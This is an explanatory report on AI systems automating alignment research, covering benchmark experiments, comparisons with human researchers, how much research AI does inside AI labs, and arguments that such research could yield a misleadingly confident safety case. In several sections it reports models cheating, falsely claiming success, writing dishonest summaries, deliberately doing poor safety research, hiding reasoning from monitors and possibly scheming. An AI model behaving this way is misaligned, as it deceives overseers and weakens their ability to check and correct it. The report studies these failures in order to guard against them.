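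In another experiment, teams of 12 agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. Both models became safer on all ten. On the smaller model, the best attempt the researchers accepted scored 22 out of 100 for safety. Other attempts scored as high as 48, but the researchers rejected every one above 22 because the models refused too many harmless requests.

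The check on refusals worked because the researchers had foreseen the problem and measured it. They had no similar check for the quality of the model's writing, for example, so the agents could have damaged it without anyone noticing.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. Chen's team then turned each idea into code and trained the model with it three times.

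The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. A team of agents needed 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10 percent of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67 percent. On sycophancy, the figures were 12 and 26 percent. At the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 6.4 hours costs about $130 in model use, not counting the GPUs. At $150 an hour, one human idea could cost $1,200.

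But the people had to submit a method without ever running it, while the agents could see what went wrong and try again, usually more than 150 times. This was a serious handicap because an idea that helped on two benchmarks but failed on the third scored zero. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, so the agents beat them with their first valid method that scored above zero. On the four faults where a human idea scored above zero and passed the capability check, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat it.

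Anthropic's headline comparison for deception makes the difference look larger still, at 85 percent for the agents and 20 percent for people. The agents' figure averages the winning methods from several runs, while the human figure averages six individual proposals, good and bad. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at about 68 percent, even though the person who wrote it could not run any experiments.

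Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. The study supports the second step. They did not test whether people could improve on the agents' methods, or how well researchers would have done with a GPU and 48 hours of their own.

### Starting from a human idea

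The researchers also gave the human ideas to new teams of agents as starting points. The 30 runs that began this way had about the same results as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In a test on jailbreaks, the researchers gave each of five agents a different human idea. The agents explored a wider range of methods at first, but after about 20 attempts they had converged as much as the other teams.

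In April, starting directions from people seemed to help, but there was only one team of each kind. The August result is stronger evidence that agents don't need a person to suggest a method for a problem like this. But every team also read a survey of methods mostly developed by people, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

People may contribute more when they decide what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents that create benchmarks, and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with the August result, since Chen and colleagues had chosen the benchmarks before their agents started.

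### What the methods teach people

Most of the agents' methods came from existing research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an already published technique. The best deception method had a less familiar name, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", but its main idea is easy to follow.

A small model may be able to name Canberra as the capital of Australia, yet go along with a document that gives it as Sydney. Training the model to ignore the document and give its own answer might teach it to contradict every document, so the agent wrote pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so it could get both right only by telling them apart. The best human proposal also trained the model to give the same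 answer with and without pressure, but it concentrated on the questions where the model had given in.

People can read and use this explanation, but the agent wrote it before training, so it is only a prediction about why the method would work. To test it, someone would have to retrain the model without the matched pairs and see whether the improvement disappeared.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on sycophancy, limiting which methods the agents could try. Agents that could only train the model to imitate example answers closed at most 6 percent of the gap, whatever data they used. When they could also train it to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, they closed 19 percent. With no restrictions, they closed 26 percent, mostly by first pushing the copy's internal activity away from sycophancy. This suggests the kind of training mattered more than the data, though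 each figure comes from a single run.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

In the main experiment, a very capable model trained much weaker ones. But if each generation of AI is to align the next, weaker models will have to train stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training on good behaviour, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but not change the training method.

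In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of data. The best set had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent.

This is an impressive result for so little data, and it comes from a model close to those that companies sell. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri audit, and the study reports no hidden test for this trial. The 65 percent is also the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure, but that procedure has to do far more than reduce ten faults.

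Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than its student, scoring 156 on a general index of AI capabilities against 158 for the early Opus. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well a model can supervise a student whose work it can't follow. And Sonnet 5 did not have to judge whether Opus was behaving well, because Petri supplied the score.

### What a higher score shows about alignment

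The first version of the paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The current version rightly drops this phrase. People chose the benchmarks after reading about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each, and any mistake they made would affect every score.

Benchmarks that seem to measure the same thing can also give conflicting results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines whether one safety score for AI agents can stand in for another, and cites an earlier study of 12 models that found little agreement among four such benchmarks. The strongest link it reports is between two tests that both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A developer who improves one score can therefore expect some progress on closely related behaviour, but shouldn't assume the model has become safer in general.

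The August study has its own evidence that raising benchmark scores eventually stops improving behavior. The researchers took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the rankings for two faults and audited each one with Petri. On prompt injection, a middling method achieved nearly all the improvement over the untrained model. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a middling one, and the lowest-ranked method made the model worse. With only four methods per fault, the pattern is uncertain. If it holds, much of the agents' later work raised the benchmark scores without making the models behave much better.

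Chen and colleagues describe three ways this kind of automation could fail. One is that some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or very rare. The audits of the two larger models used 548 conversations each. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of turning up in one of these audits, so the agents would have no score to improve. The researchers suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new fault into a test.

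Alignment research could also slow down relative to capabilities research. Five agents can run hundreds of half-hour experiments in two days, but if a fault appears only after a model has worked on something for two days, they can run only five experiments in that time. Forecasting which experiments are worth running would help if success in short experiments predicts success in long ones.

The third danger is that the automated researchers cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) as cheating, and none of these was a method the study reports. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. This argument is reasonable for Opus 4.8, but some newer models reveal less in their reasoning, and the monitor might miss an agent that tried hard to avoid it.

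People could at least inspect all these tests. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects this to change with much more capable models, when researchers may have to raise scores on tests they can't examine and only partly trust.

### A benchmark for safety research itself

The scores in the August study measure the models Claude trained, so they are only indirect evidence of how good Claude is at alignment research. Developers have few standard ways to compare AI systems on that skill. In November, frmsaul (2026) proposed in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the field build a large, general benchmark of safety research tasks. The tasks would be what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" problems, where anyone can measure how well a system has done, such as finding planted flaws in a model or making a model harder to jailbreak.

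Some narrower benchmarks already exist. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models to test auditing, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can do interpretability research with sparse autoencoders. Researchers could use a broader benchmark to decide which tasks to hand over, and to which model. It would also give companies a public ranking to compete on, and frmsaul hopes they would race to build the best safety researcher as eagerly as they now race to automate capabilities research.

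It might also expose a model that deliberately does poor safety research, which frmsaul says OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing. A model that did well on capabilities research but badly on similar safety tasks would deserve investigation. A good score on the safety tasks would be less informative, because a model that recognised the benchmark could do its best there and hold back in real work.

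frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A benchmark made only of measurable tasks could even draw effort away from those questions, because companies would get no credit for answering them. One useful addition would be tasks that test whether agents can check research as well as produce it. *Aligning Autoresearch* introduces a test of this kind, called HackBench, and finds that current research agents are not good enough at locating hacks.

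## AI's share of research inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on problems that came with a score, but most research inside an AI laboratory is harder to score. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their research their models now do. Few organisations use AI for research as heavily as these two, so their figures are some of the best evidence on how much AI speeds up research and whether people can still check the results.

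### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, it gave figures on how its researchers use coding agents.

By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, the figure was below one. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

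Agent-workdays measure running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent fixing a serious fault. To assess results, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and these may include many of the tasks that are hardest to check.

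People still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and when to train a larger system, pause work or release a model. High-level planning is only a tiny part of what the agents write. OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these figures might suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will hold it back, and a shortage of compute may too. Researchers are running more experiments than ever, for example, but they also have much more compute than in 2025.

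### Claude's share of the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but their estimate also counts scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

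Claude's share of the code also doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they may be too generous to work like their own. The share of work Claude leads is also different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

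Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose a good next step in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and showed models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Claude could therefore give a useful second opinion to researchers who are making a mistake, but researchers don't usually know when they are making one.

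### Programmers who believed they were faster

Some of the evidence from inside Anthropic is staff opinion. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they could produce around four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

A randomised trial in early 2025 gives good reason to doubt such estimates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

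The tools have improved greatly since then, and in February METR (2026) reported a second trial that suggested a speedup instead. Ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed kept tasks they didn't want to do by hand out of the trial. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that might take 20 hours without it.

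The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' work. But the trial still shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason for caution about the hours scientists say it saves them. Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

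### What eight times as much code is worth

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster research goes when people write eight times as much code. In the simplest version of the calculation by Kwa (2026), a researcher's output grows by

U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result is much less than eight because the researcher still has to do everything else, such as thinking and writing, at the old speed.

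Even 2.8 may be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after he corrects for this and assumes AI helps less with the most important code. People also ask AI for code they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, an example Kwa gives from METR. He settles on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

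A lab's rate of progress increases less than its researchers' productivity, because experiments also need compute. In Kwa's formula, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. Redwood Research guesses about 5 times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates 4 to 9 times, and suggests that sustaining the doubled pace may require 10 times as new improvements become harder to find. These estimates differ too much for anyone to reliably infer the overall speed of research from how productive people feel.

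### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the models are improving. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

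When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's public statements also left out some of its uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version of the same report called a doubling plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

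The benchmark result is still better evidence than a count of code or a staff survey, because it measures what the research produced. But METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it gives little information about how fast models are improving at fuzzy tasks, which include much of alignment research.

### When checking takes 30 percent of a project

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent checking the work. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other 70 days shrink to 7. The project then takes 37 days, so it is 2.7 times faster. Even if AI did everything except the checking instantly, the project would still take 30 days, so it would be at most 3.3 times faster.

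Checking would also take up 81 percent of the 37-day project. Doubling the speed of checking would save about 15 days and cut the project to 22, while speeding up everything else could save at most 7. Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to check faster, and the easiest way to do that is to check less carefully.

The example assumes that the amount of work to check stays the same, but AI usually increases that amount. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need four hours a day to read eight times as much. So people at Anthropic are probably reading a smaller share of the code, or reading it less closely.

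### Who reviews Claude's work

Anthropic confirms that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the company's codebase. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. This is a real gain, since people had missed all of those bugs. But the reviewer might do worse on code written by Claude if it overlooks the same kinds of mistakes as the author.

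Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. Another Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude had clearly done the task without needing correction. Better work would raise this rate, but so would less careful reading by staff, because people can't correct mistakes they don't notice. Many employees thought Claude's code was about as good as human code by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

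There is much less evidence on how the laboratories review AI-written research. Engineers can run a program and see whether it crashes, but an experiment can run without errors and still lead to the wrong conclusion. People may also lose track of their own projects. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." One remark can't show how common this is, but someone who has lost track of a project would be badly placed to review it.

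### Whether safety research gains as much

Neither OpenAI's September figures nor Anthropic's June figures separate safety research from capabilities research, so the evidence on safety research is indirect. Anthropic's two experiments with automated researchers suggest that AI can greatly speed up safety work that has a clear score. The speedup is probably much smaller for choosing what to measure or deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, because people still make most of those decisions.

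Safety researchers also have to keep up with the models. If capabilities improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to prepare for a model of any given ability. If AI also made their own work 1.5 times as fast, they would finish only three quarters as much before that model arrived as they would have without either speedup. OpenAI says it can't assume that safety will keep pace.

Capabilities research can help safety too. Pachocki (2026) notes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only after building models that reason in writing.

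### Pachocki's case for slowing down

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his essay on the same day as the company's figures on research. He expects AI systems to improve over the next few years in jumps at least as large as the recent ones, and to increasingly drive their own development. He worries most about generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training.

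He describes two ways of training a model to behave well, and a weakness in each. Developers can reward good behaviour, but this may fail in situations the training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things they should have known were off limits. Developers can also try to build on the well-behaved characters and ideas in the text a model first learned from. But if they then train the model hard enough to reach difficult goals, it may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to fit those goals.

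Nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, so developers have to watch for failures. OpenAI has mostly done this by reading models' written reasoning, which it tries not to reward or penalise, so that models have no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable. One reason is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to train many of those messages.

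He therefore hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Independent auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce those standards. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads.

OpenAI is continuing partly because it thinks automated research could help solve alignment, which was also the reasoning behind its Superalignment team. Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to develop a theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI. But he also writes that today's training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If so, AI may speed up capabilities research well before it can supply the theory he says is missing.

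Pachocki proposes slowing down as needed while directing more of the automated research at alignment. For each more capable generation of AI, developers would build a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe. AI would increasingly help produce the evidence, and people would have to decide whether to believe the argument.

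## The argument that automated alignment research could mislead

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that automated alignment research could produce a safety case that convinces careful readers but is wrong, even if none of the AI systems doing the research was trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then deploy a dangerous system while believing they had strong evidence that it was safe.

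The argument concerns a plan for each generation of AI to help align the next. Before developers deploy a new agent, people and many copies of the current agent produce an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of how likely the new agent is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on alignment research that fails while appearing to succeed. They set aside the possibility that an early agent might be scheming and sabotage the research, and the possibility that the research might fail visibly, in which case people would know they hadn't aligned the next agent. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, showing that today's agents are not scheming would not be enough to make the plan safe.

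### From a hard judgement to a mistaken deployment

The argument has four steps:

1. The research has to produce a safety assessment that is calibrated and shows a low risk.
2. Producing the assessment requires judgements that people tend to get wrong.
3. Some of the resulting errors will therefore pass review.
4. Developers may deploy the system before anyone finds these errors.

An assessor is calibrated if, among the systems they give a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one in 100 is scheming. An estimate of 30 percent could be calibrated and still be too high to justify deployment. So the research has to make the system safer as well as measure how safe it is. If the new agent will also do alignment research, people need to know whether they can judge its work well enough to assess the next agent.

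Alignment research involves hard judgements, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model shows about a much more capable agent, how to combine many uncertain results, and which research directions deserve more resources. If people make systematic mistakes in these judgements and train agents on their answers, the agents will learn the same mistakes. The people who review the agents' work will probably miss them.

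Scientists have often misjudged evidence too, but in physics later experiments usually exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They think alignment researchers are worse off still, because the most direct test of a safety assessment is to deploy the system.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. A developer who wants an AI to make money can try it with a virtual trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each test is more informative and riskier than the last, but even a careless developer could survive several failures. For superintelligence, the direct test could be catastrophic. A safe substitute, such as asking reviewers whether the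 research looks good, may measure the wrong thing.

The fourth step is weak for today's models because companies regularly find and fix faults after release. It is much stronger for a system that could cause irreversible harm or stop people from correcting it.

### Why reviewers might miss more

Alignment research done by people also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors to be harder to find in research done by AI: AI systems are trained for approval, make unfamiliar mistakes, produce a large volume of work, and make arguments that people can't follow, and their results are more closely connected.

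Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, and reviewers would catch errors in 100 of them but miss errors in another 20. Training the agent to avoid rejection might eliminate the errors in the 100 and leave those in the 20. The research would be better, with errors in 2 percent of papers instead of 12 percent, but reviewers would detect none of the remaining errors. If those errors also made results look more impressive, training might make them more common. Human researchers also want approval, but they haven't been trained so intensively to get it.

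AI agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested for scheming. Reviewers can easily check for this once someone has thought of it. Subtler clues are harder to remove, since models can sometimes identify a text's author from details that people don't notice.

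The volume of research adds to both problems. Even with a low error rate, a million papers will contain many errors, and people will have less time to read each one. If agents also design the measures that other agents try to score well on, a flaw in one measure can affect all the research that uses it.

Eventually, agents may offer arguments that people can't follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns in more data than anyone could read. No existing program could check such arguments step by step, the way several checked the Riemann proof. This worry is about future research, though, since people could still understand most of the methods that Anthropic's agents invented in 2026.

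Pfau, one of the paper's authors, thinks fuzzy judgements are too closely mixed with crisp work for people to make the judgements and leave the rest to agents. In Pfau's view, people can't realistically check every small choice an agent makes, such as what to plot.

### Misreporting by recent models

Bowkis and colleagues argue that current models already produce misleading work, citing false but convincing mathematical proofs and agents that oversell unfinished work. They also note that when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 often tried to cheat and GPT-5.5 often falsely reported success.

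Instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces a table of results from Anthropic's safety report on the model. Telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat lowered its cheating rate from 45 to 12.5 percent, while the same instructions lowered the earlier Opus 4.6's rate only from 45 to 37.5 percent. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 2.5 percent, which suggests as few as 40 attempts per model. If so, Opus 4.6 cheated on only three fewer attempts when told not to.

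Later results are mixed. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended when coding.

OpenAI also looked at its employees' real coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one task in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. At that rate, a research programme with 10,000 similar tasks would have about 25 such incidents, though not all would involve false results.

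These tests measure different things, so they don't show whether models are becoming more honest overall. They also count only detected misbehaviour. They are evidence that AI research contains errors, but much weaker evidence that those errors will escape careful review.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper it uses is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

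Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that the agent is scheming. Ten papers then each report the result of one test. A safe agent has an 80 percent chance of passing each test, and a scheming agent has a 40 percent chance. The agent passes all ten tests.

If the tests are independent, each pass halves the odds of scheming. The odds start at 1 to 4 and fall to 1 to 4,096 after ten passes, a probability of about 0.024 percent.

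Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming agent passes each test as easily as a safe one. A safe agent passes all ten tests with probability

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107

and a scheming agent passes them all with probability

0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0108.

A safe agent is only about ten times as likely as a scheming one to pass all ten tests, down from 1,024 times when the tests were independent. The chance of scheming is therefore about 2.5 percent, a hundred times higher than before. Another thousand passes would barely reduce that chance, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong.

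| Chance that the shared theory is wrong | Chance of scheming after ten passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.024% |
| 1% | 0.27% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 7.0% |

Research that tested the theory could help much more than an eleventh paper that relied on it. But someone still has to choose a number for the left-hand column, a fuzzy judgement that largely determines the answer.

Real papers can be connected in many ways. The agents that wrote them may share weights and training data, the reviewers may share biases, and the experiments may use the same methods. Comparing papers two at a time won't reveal connections that appear only when three or more are considered together. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, knowing how the first landed doesn't help predict how the second landed or whether the two match. But someone who knows both how the first landed and whether they match can work out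 how the second landed.

The reliability of different papers can also become linked suddenly. If a future agent learned gradient hacking, which means deliberately influencing its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do this would become unreliable at the same time. Overlooking this risk would be comparable to the mistake banks made before the 2008 financial crisis, when they underestimated how many mortgages would fail together if house prices fell.

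People could simplify the assessment by asking an agent to pick the few most important papers, but they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian belief networks could help. These are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and engineers sometimes use them when writing safety cases. They would make known dependencies easier to account for, but somebody would still have to notice the dependencies.

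### Comparing AI research with human research

Human researchers also share assumptions, especially in a small field where many people read the same papers and work for the same few companies. Pfau argues that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If one model, or a few similar ones, did most of the research, much of that independence would disappear.

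Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment gives Pfau's argument some support, since the nine agents without starting directions soon settled on a few similar ideas. But it doesn't show how often agents make the same mistakes, or whether they do so more than human alignment researchers. The argument is a good reason to give a thousand papers by one model less weight than a thousand independent papers, though how much less is an open question.

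Laboratories could use several different models. Resolution, a research organisation that Pfau helped to found in 2026 with Geoffrey Irving, another of the paper's authors, plans to let models check their work against a model from another family. This should catch some errors that come from one company's training, but it will be less useful for those that the models learned from the same human writing or from human graders with the same blind spots.

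AI agents could also repeat every important experiment, which human scientists rarely have the time or money to do. Repetition exposes coding mistakes and lucky results, but it won't reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. In the example with ten papers, repeating the tests would not change the 10 percent chance that the theory behind them was wrong.

Checking a result by a different method is more useful. Resolution wants to combine mathematical theory with experiments so that each can expose false progress in the other. Its founders think a proof can be worth a thousand experiments, but they acknowledge that their proofs will concern simplified models and will also need experimental tests.

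People might instead trust AI research less. If they know that many papers are flawed but can't tell which, they might give a million AI papers only as much weight as a few thousand human ones. They would avoid false confidence, but lose much of the benefit of automation. This seems plausible among cautious researchers, but a company that wants to release a model has more reason to accept favourable evidence uncritically. Even a cautious reader has to guess how much less weight to give AI papers.

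### Small steps and second chances

If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, people may find mistakes while the consequences are still small. A commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* found it reassuring that AI progress has been rapid but very continuous, with models released more and more often. The note treats the size of these steps in capability as an important point of disagreement.

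Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that alignment researchers "don't necessarily get more than one shot", though he added that it isn't exactly one shot either, because current models provide some evidence. He thinks people at the AI companies are too reassured by current models. He thinks models' behaviour might change when they become too capable for people to judge their work.

Irving gives an example from the board game Go. A program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Irving was once a strong amateur, and he noticed that his own play got worse when he faced too many weak players. A Go programmer can discover the problem by bringing in a stronger opponent, but people supervising a model more capable than themselves may have no equivalent test.

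Small steps can also create false confidence. Suppose a safety assessment assumes that the model can't reliably tell a test from real use. This might be true for nine generations of models and false for the tenth. The first nine deployments would go well, and people would trust the assumption most just before it failed. To avoid this, they would have to retest the assumption for each new model instead of relying on its past success.

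Developers have had mixed success fixing faults in current models. Irving points out that companies have tried hard to stop reward hacking, yet the models they release still do it. But dishonest coding summaries fell from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce some faults once they can measure them. Neither example shows how well developers would handle a fault that their tests missed.

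### Practising on easier tasks

Developers might avoid many of these errors by training agents to make better judgements. Rewarding the answers people approve of isn't enough, because people often approve of wrong answers on these tasks. Developers could instead train agents on similar tasks that people can grade, and hope the skill carries over.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. The agent might predict them equally well whether it learns what makes models honest or only what makes them do well on those tests.

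The difference would appear when the agent designed a new experiment, but then somebody would have to judge whether the experiment measured honesty, which people can't reliably do. A high score on the easier task therefore can't show that the skill has carried over to the harder one.

Developers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over to the hard task, or some way to check performance on it. Pachocki says nobody has a satisfactory theory of this kind. Debate and other forms of scalable oversight might provide the check, though Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods can't yet combine connected pieces of uncertain evidence into a safety assessment.

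The check could cover just a sample of an agent's work. If experts could reliably judge 50 of its experiment designs, even if each took several weeks, developers could see whether agents that did well on the easier task also designed better experiments. But if the experts all had the same blind spot, spending longer on each design might not help.

Some people expect that training models on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will improve their judgement more generally, a view Bowkis and colleagues attribute to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Models have become good at writing, for example, even though nobody can state exact rules for good prose. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers can train models on it directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about how models will do on tasks where human judgement fails.

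When they worked together at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, Irving and Amodei disagreed about whether a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as it became more capable. Amodei thought it would, but Irving doubted that this would hold beyond human level. His later experience at DeepMind added to his doubts. Around 2022, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

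Sparrow was far less capable than current models, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave. Irving accepts that models may generalise better as they improve, but thinks developers rely on this too heavily. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about whether an agent's skills will carry over from training to real use, because developers can keep training it on the work it does after deployment.

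### Experiments with known answers

To study these problems, researchers need tasks that have known answers but are hard for the people supervising them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can judge, and research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers could use either kind to test whether practice on an easier task improves performance on the hard one.

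Researchers could also give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the early part of a finished project, then compare how it continues the work with what the original team did. They could test how well agents combine correlated evidence by asking for forecasts of events that tend to happen together. An agent that treated those events as independent would make recognisable errors.

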